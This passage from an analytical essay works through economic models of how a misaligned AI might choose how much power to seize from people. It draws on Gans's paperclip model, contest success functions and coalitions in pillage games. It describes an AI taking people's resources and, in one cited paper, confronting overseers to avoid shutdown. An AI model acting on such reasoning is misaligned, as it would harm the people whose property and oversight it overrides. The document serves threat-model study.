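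Influence also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the policy experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In Gans's model, an AI spends resources once to reach a level of power and then keeps it. A persuader may have to keep spending them to maintain its influence.

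### From opinions to power over a society

None of these experiments measured what it would cost to be able to take other people's property. In the closest one, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. So AI can persuade people to give up money as well as change their survey answers, but these were small donations to a good cause, and persuading people to give up their houses would be much harder.

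The experiments also tested individual conversations in which nobody argued the other side. In an election, rival campaigns could use the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models might then gain the most influence, since they could decide which positions their systems will argue for. Such a company would not need to win people over one by one, so we can learn little about what its influence would cost from experiments on individual conversations.

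Political power often depends on passing a threshold, so even a reliable estimate of the cost of changing opinions would not give the cost of power. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. A party that raises its support from 40% to 49% may still not control the government, while two more points may give it control of taxes, police and courts. Even if each point costs more than the last, as convexity requires, the final two could bring far more power for the money than the first nine.

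## Choosing how much power to acquire

An AI that knows what each level of power would bring in and use up can pick the level that leaves it with the most. In other words, it looks for the largest value of its net resources,

*N*(*y*) = *F*(*y*) − *c*(*y*), with *y* between 0 and 1.

Assume for now that more resources always mean a higher payoff, and that nobody stronger takes the AI's gains away. In the examples below, people own 1 unit of resources in total, so an AI that takes 0.3 takes 30% of what they own.

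If power were free, the AI could choose the maximum, because a stronger AI can rob everyone a weaker one could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves more generally that an agent's best expected result never gets worse when it gains new options, as long as its old ones stay available at no extra cost and keep their value. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice may take time, change the environment or provoke a response, in which case the old options lose some of their value and the proof no longer applies. Paying for power has the same effect, since an AI that has spent 0.4 on becoming strong cannot recover the 0.4 by becoming weak again.

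### Where the next unit stops paying

Write *c*′(*y*) for the marginal cost of power, the rate at which the cost rises at level *y*. The marginal gain is *f*(*y*), the holdings of the people at that level. Net resources therefore change at the rate

*N*′(*y*) = *f*(*y*) − *c*′(*y*).

If *f*(*y*) is greater than *c*′(*y*), the AI does better with slightly more power, and if it is smaller, with slightly less. At an interior optimum, therefore, *f*(*y*) = *c*′(*y*), which economists call the first-order condition.

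The slope of net resources is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so the AI needs a second-order condition to tell peaks from dips. At a peak, marginal cost must rise at least as fast as marginal gain, so *f*′(*y*) ≤ *c*″(*y*). If it rises strictly faster, the point is higher than its immediate neighbours, though a distant point may be higher still.

Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, gives a procedure that avoids the trap. Find every point in the range where the slope is zero, work out the value at each of them and at the two ends of the range, and choose the largest. For a smooth function on an interval, the maximum cannot be anywhere else. That leaves three possible outcomes:

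| Best choice | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| No power (*y* = 0) | *f*(0) ≤ *c*′(0) |
| An interior optimum | *f*(*y*) = *c*′(*y*) and *f*′(*y*) ≤ *c*″(*y*) |
| Maximal power (*y* = 1) | *f*(1) ≥ *c*′(1) |

More than one row can hold in the same case, which is why the last step of the procedure compares the values themselves.

In the simplest case, everybody owns the same amount, so *f*(*s*) = 1 and *F*(*y*) = *y*. Let the cost be *c*(*y*) = *ky*²/2, where a larger *k* means a higher cost of power. The marginal cost is *ky*, which equals the marginal gain of 1 when *y* = 1/*k*. If 1/*k* is more than 1, the AI overtakes everyone before its marginal cost reaches the marginal gain. Its best level of power is therefore the smaller of 1 and 1/*k*.

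With *k* = 2, the AI stops acquiring power at 0.5. It takes half of all resources, uses 0.25 of the total to gain that power and has 0.25 left for paperclips. With maximum power it would take all the resources, but it would use them all to gain that power and have none left for paperclips.

With *k* = 0.8, the formula gives a level of 1.25, but the maximum is 1, so the AI goes to 1. At that level, additional power still brings in resources at a rate of 1 and uses them at a rate of only 0.8. The AI takes everything, uses 0.4 to become the strongest agent and has 0.6 left for paperclips. The people who owned the resources lose all of them, whether the AI uses them for power or for paperclips. Gans argues that the catastrophe happens because the AI uses enough resources to become the most powerful agent, even though it does not turn everything into paperclips.

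In this case, the AI always acquires some power, no matter how difficult that becomes, because the first small amount takes almost nothing to get and the weakest people own as much as anyone else. With *k* = 100, the best level of power is 0.01.

### Gans's conditions for maximal power

Gans's Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make *y* = 1 the best choice:

(i) *f*′(*s*) ≤ *c*″(*s*) for every *s*, and *f*(1) > *c*′(1);

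(ii) *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*.

Under condition (ii), each step up the ranking gains the AI more than it costs, so the AI has no reason to stop. Under condition (i), the marginal gain never rises faster than the marginal cost, and the last step still gains the AI more than it costs.

Gans presents these as alternatives, but any case that meets (i) also meets (ii). The first half of (i) means that the net gain from a step, *f*(*s*) − *c*′(*s*), never grows as the AI climbs, so it is smallest at the last step. The second half makes the net gain positive there, so it is positive at every step, which is condition (ii). The proposition would therefore cover the same cases without (i). Condition (i) is still useful because an analyst who knows that net gains never grow has to check only the last step. In the example with *k* = 0.8, that means comparing 1 with 0.8.

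Neither condition is necessary for maximal power to be optimal. With *k* = 1 in the same example, the last step yields no net gain or loss. Both conditions fail because they require a net gain from that step, but maximal power is still optimal because every earlier step yields one. This exception is a technicality, but larger ones arise when later steps recover resources lost in earlier ones.

The exact condition follows from what it means to be a maximum, which is that no permitted choice does better. Level 1 is a best choice if *N*(1) ≥ *N*(*y*) for every *y*, or, after rearranging,

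*F*(1) − *F*(*y*) ≥ *c*(1) − *c*(*y*) for every *y* from 0 to 1.

The left side is the total the AI would still gain by going from *y* to the top, and the right side is the total cost of doing so. The gain must cover the cost from every *y* where the AI might have stopped. Condition (ii) is stricter because it requires the gain from each step to cover the cost of that step.

### When stronger people own more

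Now keep the cost *ky*²/2 but let holdings rise with strength, so that *f*(*s*) = 2*s* and *F*(*y*) = *y*². People still own 1 unit in total. Net resources become

*N*(*y*) = (1 − *k*/2)*y*².

If *k* is below 2, this keeps rising as power increases, so the AI chooses maximal power. If *k* is above 2, it falls from the start, so the AI chooses none. If *k* is exactly 2, it is zero at every level of power, so the AI is indifferent. The table compares this case with the case where everyone owns the same amount.

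| *k* | Best level, equal holdings | Net resources | Best level, stronger people richer | Net resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The cost is the same convex function on both sides of the table, so a convex cost does not guarantee that the AI will choose an intermediate amount of power. Convexity only ensures that marginal cost never falls as power increases. An interior optimum requires marginal cost to overtake marginal gain, but here both start at zero and rise linearly, so the steeper one is larger at every level of power above zero.

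Gans's condition (i) fails for every *k* in this case, because it requires *k* to be both at least 2 and less than 2. Condition (ii) holds for any *k* below 2 except at *s* = 0, where gain and cost are both zero, and this single point doesn't affect the total.

The jump makes little difference to the AI, whose net resources fall from 0.05 to nothing as *k* goes from 1.9 to 2.1. But everyone else goes from losing everything they own to losing none of it. This matters to anyone who hopes to restrain such an AI by making power take more resources to acquire. With equal holdings, each increase in *k* above 1 leaves people with a little more. When the strong are richer, raising *k* from 0.8 to 1.9 protects nobody, even though a further increase of 0.2 would protect everyone.

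*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model. Its misaligned agent has goals that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. They may shut it down, and it can remove that risk by confronting them at a cost. Confrontation is not worthwhile above a critical cost, which depends on the probability of shutdown and on how much the agent values the future. Because this agent can only confront or not confront, any switch in its behaviour has to be abrupt. Gans's AI can also switch abruptly, even though it could choose any level of power between 0 and 1.

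Maximal power looks much less attractive if the weak own more than the strong. Suppose holdings fall steadily to zero at the top of the ranking, so that *f*(*s*) = 2(1 − *s*). The AI then gains nothing from the final step, so it stops short whenever that step has a cost. With the cost *ky*²/2, its best level of power is 2/(2 + *k*), or about 0.71 when *k* is 0.8. With the same *k*, maximal power was optimal in both columns of the table.

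### Losing resources on the way to the top

In the next case, stronger people are again richer, with *f*(*s*) = 2*s*, but every unit of power costs the same amount, so *c*(*y*) = 0.8*y*. This linear cost function is still convex.

| Power level | Takings | Cost of power | Net resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
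| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Maximal power is the best choice, although both of Gans's conditions fail. Condition (i) fails because the marginal gain rises while the marginal cost stays flat. Condition (ii) fails because the marginal cost exceeds the marginal gain below 0.4. The exact condition, however, holds. Moving from level *y* to the maximum of 1 gains 1 − *y*², or (1 − *y*)(1 + *y*), and costs 0.8(1 − *y*). Dividing both by 1 − *y* reduces the condition to 1 + *y* ≥ 0.8, which is true at every level below the maximum.

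Marginal gain equals marginal cost only at a power level of 0.4, where net resources are lowest. Net resources equal (*y* − 0.4)² − 0.16, so the curve has the same shape as the one in an exercise by Osborne, which asks for the largest value of (*x* − 1/3)² for *x* between 0 and 1. That function has zero slope at its minimum, *x* = 1/3, and reaches its maximum at *x* = 1. Someone who solved only the first-order condition would predict that the AI seeks moderate power, when its best choice is to seek all of it.

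Such an AI would also be wasteful. It would take everything people own, use up 80% of it becoming strong enough to take it, and make paperclips out of the remaining 20%.

### Paying for power out of the takings

An AI that meets the exact condition would prefer to have the most power, but it may not be able to acquire it. In the last case, Gans's AI could not, because it starts with nothing and pays for power with what it takes from others. The weakest people own too little for robbing them to cover the cost of the power needed to do it.

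The AI needs starting capital to cross the gap. If it begins with *w* and climbs gradually, it has *w* + *N*(*y*) at level *y*, which must never be negative. The lowest point of *N*(*y*) is −0.16, so the AI needs at least 0.16 to start. With exactly that much, it has nothing left at level 0.4 and ends up with 0.36 at the top. If it begins with only 0.1, its capital runs out at a level of about 0.155. An AI that can foresee this keeps its 0.1 and seeks no power at all. If it had to reach the top before it could take anything, it would need the full 0.8 in advance.

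The capital might come from resources that nobody owns. Gans's description of the economy allows for these, although the paper's analysis of power leaves them out and treats people as owning everything. An unowned stock of 0.16 would be enough. A loan would also work in principle, but a lender who understood the plan would refuse, because an AI at the top of the ranking could keep the loan and take the rest of the lender's property.

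Gans notices the problem of finance and adds a condition for it. For any level the AI is aiming at, its takings must exceed the cost of a slightly higher level:

*F*(*y*) > *c*(*y* + d*y*),

where d*y* is a very small increase. Gans infers that *c*(0) must be zero, so that the AI can rob the weakest person for free. Taken literally, however, the condition fails at *y* = 0 even then. Takings at that point are zero, and zero cannot be greater than a cost that is itself zero or more. Robbing one person does not help, because each individual's share is vanishingly small.

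One version that works requires that *c*(0) = 0 and that net resources never be negative as power increases. An AI that gains power in small steps then needs at most a tiny amount of resources to begin. With equal holdings and *k* = 2, a first step to level 0.01 costs 0.0001 and brings in 0.01, which more than covers the second step. A smaller first step needs even less. Small steps don't help when each unit of power costs 0.8 and the weak own almost nothing, because the same first step then costs 0.008 and brings in 0.0001.

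If condition (ii) holds and *c*(0) is zero, no gap can appear, because net resources rise from the first step. Gans is therefore right that an AI in this position can take everything. The problem arises only outside the two conditions, where an AI may want maximal power but lack the resources to acquire it. A fixed cost can cause the same problem for an AI that wants only moderate power. If the AI in the first case, with *k* = 2, had to spend 0.05 before it could gain any power, its best level would still be 0.5, but it could reach that level only if it had 0.05 to begin with.

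Delay also makes power less worth seeking, because the AI bears the cost before it gains the resources. Suppose it values later resources at only three quarters of what it values resources now. In the case with the gap, reaching the top then brings in the equivalent of 0.75 at a cost of 0.8, so the AI prefers no power even if it has the means to reach the top. Bostrom considered a case where discounting the future doesn't deter an agent. The agent would still keep sending probes into space indefinitely, because it discounts the cost of a probe launched in a hundred million years by the same factor as the resources the probe would collect. That argument works because each probe's cost also lies in the future, close to the gain.

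### Diminishing returns and having enough

The calculations so far have maximised resources, but the AI cares about its payoff, π(*N*(*y*)). As long as π always rises with resources, the same level of power maximises both. Osborne describes a payoff function as a way of representing a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A level of power that leaves the AI with more resources than another ranks higher, and how much higher doesn't affect the choice.

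Three AIs whose payoffs are *N*, the square root of *N* and the square of *N* all choose a power level of 0.5 in the case with equal holdings and *k* = 2. A level of 0.25 leaves 0.1875 units, which gives them payoffs of about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.04. A level of 0.5 leaves 0.25 units, which gives them 0.25, 0.5 and about 0.06. The slope of the payoff, π′(*N*) × *N*′(*y*), shows the same result. If π′ is always positive, the slope is zero only where *N*′(*y*) is zero.

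An AI that is certain how its attempt to gain power will turn out seeks just as much power whether it values every paperclip equally or values each one far less than the one before. If the attempt could fail, how quickly additional paperclips lose value to the AI affects how much it is willing to risk.

Satiation is different from diminishing returns, because a satiated agent gains nothing from further resources. Suppose the AI can use at most 0.3 units. With equal holdings and *k* = 0.8, it reaches 0.3 units after costs at a power level of about 0.35, and every level from there to 1 gives it the same payoff. Maximal power is therefore still one of its best choices, and Gans's proposition holds in a weak form, but even a slight dislike of power would keep the AI at 0.35. An AI that could use 0.7 units would behave as if it had no limit, because in this case it can never have more than 0.6.

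Several writers doubt that limits of this kind would last. Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips as long as nothing else it could do is worth more, even though each count is worth much less than the one before. Gans adds that such an AI has no other purpose to occupy it and needs an outsider to be sure that the job is complete. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one insatiable preference is enough to make an agent's preferences as a whole insatiable. People, for example, want only so much oxygen but want other things without limit. An AI with many goals would probably have at least one that could never be fully satisfied.

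In Gans's model this argument is correct. Suppose that beyond 0.3 units the AI still gains from extra resources, but at one hundredth of the earlier rate. Its payoff then keeps rising with power, so it chooses maximal power. But increasing its power from 0.35 to 1 adds only 0.003 to its payoff, compared with 0.3 if the earlier rate had continued. Any drawback to power worth more than 0.003 to the AI, and not already counted in *c*(*y*), would stop it. The argument therefore depends mostly on Bostrom's proviso that acquiring resources has no relevant drawback. The supplement adds that even an AI that wants no more resources could have a reason to seek power, because it could regard people as a threat if they might build a rival AI.

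Developers could also satisfy an AI's wants themselves. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as wanting high scores from whatever grades the AI's work. The developers would satisfy the preference as long as they did not catch the AI undermining their control. In the model, an AI that can use only 0.3 units and is given 0.3 units gains nothing from power.

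The same gift would affect an AI with no limit very differently. In the case with the gap, such an AI needs only 0.16 units to get to the top. Redwood Research recognises a related danger, that an AI which also has more ambitious goals could concentrate on them once its simple wants were met. Choosing a gift that can't be spent on power, such as a high score for an AI that wants high scores, can reduce the first problem.

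### Learning to use more

In Gans's model, an AI that can use only certain metals can invest in better technology, which may remove that limit. If it puts θ units into research, it can use *r*(θ) units in total, where *r* never falls but rises more and more slowly. That leaves *r*(θ) − θ units for paperclips. The AI keeps investing until one more unit of research makes only one more unit usable, so that *r*′(θ) = 1, or until it can use everything there is.

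Whether satiation disappears depends on how productive research is. Suppose an AI is already stronger than every human, and people still own 1 unit in total. If *r*(θ) is the square root of θ, the AI spends 0.25 on research, learns to use 0.5 and leaves the other half of the world's resources alone, because learning to use them would take more resources than it would gain. If research is twice as productive, so that *r*(θ) is twice the square root, the same 0.25 makes everything usable and the AI takes it all. Bostrom similarly says that even an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, for example because developing it would take too many resources for the expected benefit.

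Gans analyses research and power separately, dropping θ from the notation for power. An AI that must spend resources on both may stop earlier than either analysis suggests. This happens with the more productive kind of research, equal holdings and *k* = 0.8, if the AI can use only the resources its technology can handle, whether for paperclips, research or power. To take and use a share *y* of all resources, it must spend 0.4*y*² on power and 0.25*y*² on research. Its net resources are then *y* − 0.65*y*², which is highest at a power level of about 0.77. If either research or power required no resources, the AI would take everything.

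### An agent that also values power

Suppose now that the AI values power for its own sake at *b* per unit, in addition to the resources that power brings. If each unit of resources is worth 1 to it, its payoff is *N*(*y*) + *by*. With equal holdings and the cost *ky*²/2, its best level of power is the smaller of 1 and (1 + *b*)/*k*. With *k* = 2, raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 moves the optimum from 0.5 to 0.75. Net resources fall from 0.25 to about 0.19, so the AI gives up a quarter of its paperclips for extra power that it values only for its own sake. If *b* is 1, it acquires the maximum power and has no net resources left for making paperclips.

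The value of a unit of resources matters for this AI, because it is trading one thing it wants against another. If each unit were worth 2 to it instead of 1, its best level of power would be 0.625. An AI that wants power only as a means would stay at 0.5 whatever a unit was worth. But an observer who saw an AI stop at 0.75 could not tell whether it valued power in itself or wanted only paperclips and faced a lower cost, with *k* at about 1.33.

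Later in *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans introduces an extreme case, an AI that values only power. It uses everything it takes to become stronger, and stops only when it lacks the resources for the next step or has reached the highest level. With equal holdings, it can reach any level up to 2/*k*, twice the level where the paperclip AI would choose to stop. With *k* = 4, the paperclip AI stops at 0.25 and the power-seeking one at 0.5. Gans concludes that "the greater risk is an old-fashioned one", in which a person builds an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds.

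## When others resist

In Gans's model, people do nothing to protect what they own. Real owners buy locks, hire guards and patch their software, so what an attacker gets depends on how much both sides spend.

### A formula for conflict

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function. This is a formula that gives each side's share of what they are fighting over, or its chance of winning all of it, from the effort that both put in. Gordon Tullock used the most common version in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to win favours such as a government licence. If the two sides put in efforts *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, side 1's share is

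*e*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*e*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *e*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>).

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly a lead in effort turns into a larger share. Equal efforts always give equal shares. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort gets 59% if *m* is 0.5, 67% if *m* is 1, 89% if *m* is 3 and 99.9% if *m* is 10.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes one way to derive the formula, in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by luck and the better performance wins. The less luck matters, the higher *m* is. Weapons and organisation also affect *m*. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War made conflict more decisive than the feudal levies of medieval Europe did.

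An agent that cares only about its average result values half of 100 tonnes of steel as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it, so the examples below use shares.

### Attacking a fixed defence

Suppose an AI is trying to take *X* tonnes of steel from owners who have already spent *d* tonnes on defence. If *m* is 1 and the AI spends *e* tonnes on the attack, it has

*Xe*/(*e* + *d*) − *e*

left afterwards. One more tonne of effort brings in *Xd*/(*e* + *d*)², which shrinks as *e* grows. The AI does best to stop when that tonne brings in exactly one tonne, so its best effort is

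*e* = √(*Xd*) − *d*,

or zero if *d* is at least *X*. Let *X* be 100. If the owners have spent 25 tonnes on defence, the AI spends 25, takes half of the steel and has 25 tonnes left. If they have spent only 4, it spends 16, takes 80% and has 64 left.

At its best level of effort, the AI takes a share of 1 − √(*d*/*X*), which is below 100% if there is any defence at all, because taking the last few tonnes would use up more than it gains. Against a defence of 25, taking 90% would use up 225 tonnes, and taking 99% would use up 2,475. In general, taking a share *p* uses up *dp*/(1 − *p*) tonnes. This amount is convex in *p*, as Gans assumed the cost of power to be, but it rises without limit as *p* approaches 1, so taking everything can't be the best choice.

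The defence of 25 tonnes is the owners' best choice if they expect an attack of 25, and also if they must commit to a defence before the AI chooses the size of its attack. Together, the two sides then use up half the steel they are fighting over. To deter the attack altogether, the owners would have to use 100 tonnes, as much steel as they are trying to protect.

Defenders often have an advantage that the basic formula leaves out. If each tonne of defence counts as much as two tonnes of attack, 25 tonnes of defence count as 50, and the AI takes only 29%.

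The next table keeps the defence at 25 tonnes, without that advantage, and changes the decisiveness.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | AI's best effort | Share it takes | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 41% | 29 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 42 | 83% | 41 |
| 10 | 35 | 96% | 62 |
| 100 | 27 | 99.7% | 73 |

At very high values of *m*, the AI needs to spend only slightly more than the owners to take almost everything. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that as *m* goes to infinity, the larger force becomes certain to win. The jungle economy in Gans's model follows this rule, so the model describes the most decisive kind of conflict possible.

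High decisiveness also means that a slightly larger defence can stop an attack altogether. If *m* is 1, each extra tonne of defence saves the owners a little more steel, until at 100 tonnes the AI gives up. If *m* is 3, the AI takes 67% of the steel against a defence of 52 tonnes but doesn't attack against a defence of 54. It doesn't switch to a smaller attack, because small efforts use more than they bring in. Even against a defence of 25 tonnes, an effort of 10 tonnes would bring in only 6.

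### Peace and surrender

The formula implies that an owner who puts no effort into defence loses everything to an attacker who makes even the slightest effort. If both sides disarmed, either could take everything with very little effort, so they would not stay disarmed. Surrender is unstable for a similar reason, since the winner would keep reducing its effort until resistance was worthwhile again.

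Hirshleifer objected that peace and surrender both happen. A conqueror also rarely gets everything, even from people who don't resist, because finding and extracting all the spoils takes effort. He proposed a formula in which shares depend on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio:

1 / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>).

Here the e with the exponent is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *k* has the same role as *m*. In one of his examples, *k* is 0.04, and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The side that values it more puts in effort worth about 66 and gets 93% of the prize. The other side does best by not fighting, and gets the remaining 7%. If both sides value the prize at 100, neither fights, because no amount of effort would gain more than was put in.

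Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited fighting on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that never become less effective. The difference formula suits conflicts where the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, an AI would also take less than everything, even if nobody resisted.

### When both sides can produce or fight

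So far we have assumed that the steel already exists, but people who spend more on fighting usually produce less. Hirshleifer and Skaperdas developed a model of this choice, often called "guns versus butter", in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Each side divides its resources between fighting and production. Neither can seize the other's resources, but everything they produce goes into one pot, which they divide according to the contest success function.

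Let side 1 have resources *R*<sub>1</sub> and side 2 have *R*<sub>2</sub>, with *m* equal to 1. Total production is

*T* = *R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>.

If side 1 moves one more unit from production to fighting, its share of *T* rises by *e*<sub>2</sub>/(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)². In return it gives up its share of the unit that it no longer produces, which is *e*<sub>1</sub>/(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>). The gain and the loss are equal when

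*e*<sub>2</sub>*T* = *e*<sub>1</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>).

The same reasoning for side 2 gives *e*<sub>1</sub>*T* = *e*<sub>2</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>). Both equations can hold only if the two efforts are equal, and each side then spends a quarter of the two sides' combined resources on fighting.

Suppose one side has 150 units and the other has 50. Each spends 50 on fighting, which leaves the poorer side with nothing and the richer side with 100 to put into production. They split the resulting 100 units equally, so the richer side falls from 150 to 50 and the poorer side ends with the 50 it started with.

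Hirshleifer (1991) named this result in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, rather than falling further behind as one might expect, because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Hirshleifer used the idea to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

The shares stay equal only while the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's spending on fighting. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, it needs more than *m*/(*m* + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third if *m* is 1. The case of 150 and 50 is exactly at that limit. With 180 and 20, the poorer side spends all 20 units on fighting and would spend more if it could. The richer side does best by spending about 43, which gets it 68% of production, still well below the 90% of resources it started with. The poorer side more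 than doubles what it has.

| Starting resources | *m* | Spent on fighting | Final holdings | Richer side's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50% |
| 150 and 50 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50% |
| 180 and 20 | 1 | 43 and 20 | 94 and 43 | 68% |
| 150 and 50 | 3 | 68 and 50 | 59 and 23 | 72% |
| 150 and 50 | 5 | 69 and 50 | 68 and 14 | 83% |

The paradox weakens as conflict becomes more decisive, and it eventually reverses. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if the conflict is decisive enough. If the two sides start with resources of 150 and 50, the richer side's share rises above its initial 75% once the decisiveness parameter *m* passes about 3.4.

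### What the paradox depends on

The equality depends on everything either side produces going into a common pot that both compete for. The richer side therefore gets no special benefit from its own production, and each side gives up the same amount by moving a unit of resources from production into fighting.

Caruso (2012), in *Differentials in Property Rights in a two sector-economy*, adds a kind of production that nobody can seize. Each side puts some of its resources there, then spends a quarter of their combined remaining resources on fighting. If they start with 200 units in total and together put 40 into safe production, each spends 40 on fighting instead of 50. The more productive the safe activity is, the less they fight. Caruso argues that governments in countries at risk of civil war should therefore support farming and small manufacturing, which are harder for armed groups to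 seize than oil.

The result also no longer holds under risk aversion, or when the two sides' contributions to production work better together than apart. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that in either case the side with more resources tends to have more power.

When productivity is unequal, the less productive side can end up with more. If one side produces four times as much from each unit of resources and *m* is 1, it devotes half as much to fighting as the other and gets only a third of the total, because its effort is worth more in production than in fighting. Skaperdas gives the example of poor tribal federations from Central Asia that conquered richer settled states, though he warns that productive countries can also be powerful.

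On this reasoning, an AI that is exceptionally good at making paperclips would have more reason to avoid conflict, because it would give up more paperclips for each tonne of steel it diverted to fighting. This assumes that the AI is no better than its opponents at fighting. If its abilities also made each tonne of steel more effective in fighting, that could cancel its reason for restraint.

The paradox favours the poorer side, so it sometimes helps people who face a stronger AI, but at first the poorer side would probably be the AI. If the AI is the side with 20 in the case of 180 and 20, it puts everything into fighting, produces nothing and ends up with 43 units for its paperclips. It would take far more if people could not fight back. Their resistance limits how much the AI takes, but the AI still has a reason to attack.

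### From a balance to dominance

So far the two sides have fought only once, over what they produced. If they can also seize the resources they fight with, the side that wins one fight can fight harder in the next.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when anarchy can last under these conditions. By anarchy he meant a system in which people seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system can be orderly, since each side may settle into a stable division of its effort between fighting and using what it holds. He concluded that this order lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly (that is, if decisiveness is low) and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may turn into a hierarchy or into "amorphy", his term for a formless condition.

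In a simple example, two sides fight over the same land every year, and each puts the same fraction of its land's yield into fighting. If one side has *r* times as much land as the other this year, it will have *r*<sup>*m*</sup> times as much next year, where *m* is the decisiveness of fighting. If the ratio starts at 4 and *m* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 2, then 1.4, then 1.2, and the two sides approach equality. If *m* is 1, it stays at 4. If *m* is 1.5, it rises to 8, then about 23, then about 108, and soon one side has practically all the land.

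The dividing line in this example is a decisiveness of 1. It would shift if, for example, the weaker side put a larger fraction of its yield into fighting, as the paradox of power suggests it might. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) reached the same general conclusion without a single cut-off. He argued that one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low, because each success makes the next more likely.

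An agent can become dominant in this way without being able to take everything in one attack. Under the formula, when *m* is 1.5, each year's winner stops well short of taking all the land but still ends up with nearly all of it.

### Coalitions of the weak

In Gans's model, the AI only needs to be as strong as the strongest person, because nobody helps anyone else. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) analyses what happens when people can join forces. In a pillage game, any coalition can rob any less powerful coalition without losing anything itself. The stronger side always wins, as in the jungle economy, but power now belongs to groups.

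In one version, a group's power is its total wealth. If three people have 50, 25 and 25 tonnes, the richest is stronger than either of the others alone. But after robbing one of them, the richest would have 75 tonnes and could rob the other, so the other has a reason to help the first victim. Together the two poorer people have 50 tonnes, so the richest is not stronger than they are and can take nothing. With 51 tonnes, the richest could take everything. Jordan's solution, the stable set, describes balances of power like this one, which hold because people look ahead to the next robbery, not because they have promised to help each other.

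When others resist, an AI would need more power than all of them combined, which is much harder than matching the strongest individual. But once it reached that point, the resistance would end abruptly.

The bar also depends on what makes a group powerful. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, the larger group is more powerful, and wealth only breaks ties. Only those who directly gain or lose are counted. A rich AI could therefore rob one person but not two people who stood together, however poor they were. This protection would disappear if copies of the AI counted as members of its coalition. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) let some members add more than others to a coalition's power. They found that a game with three agents then has either exactly one stable set or none, so a balance does not always exist.

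Joining forces also helps the owners when conflict is less decisive. Suppose ten owners have 10 tonnes each, and each has spent 0.4 tonnes on defence. The AI can use the same force against one owner after another, just as Gans's AI spends resources on its power only once. If *m* is 1 and each owner fights alone, the AI does best by spending about 6 tonnes, and it takes 94% of the owners' 100 tonnes. If the ten bring their combined defence of 4 tonnes to every fight, the AI does best by spending 16 tonnes, and it takes 80%. Its gain after subtracting what it spends falls from 88 tonnes to 64.

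A tonne used for joint defence protects all ten owners, so each would prefer the others to contribute. They may also quarrel over how to divide what they save. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if groups could commit in advance to a way of sharing, larger groups would mean less conflict, and a single group of everyone would be best. When members instead fight over the division, forming groups still reduces conflict overall. But if managing these disputes uses any resources, a single group of everyone is generally no longer the most efficient arrangement. An alliance of all humans against an AI would face the same difficulty, and the AI could make it worse by offering some members a better deal.

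### How decisive would a conflict with an AI be?

Nobody has measured how decisive a conflict with an advanced AI would be, though the theory suggests what to look at. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions even for ordinary conflicts.

Flaws that give access to many computers at once, like those Schneier describes, would make such a conflict more decisive, because a side only slightly better at searching could find one first and gain far more. Software also doesn't tire, which removes one of Hirshleifer's reasons why a winner might not take everything.

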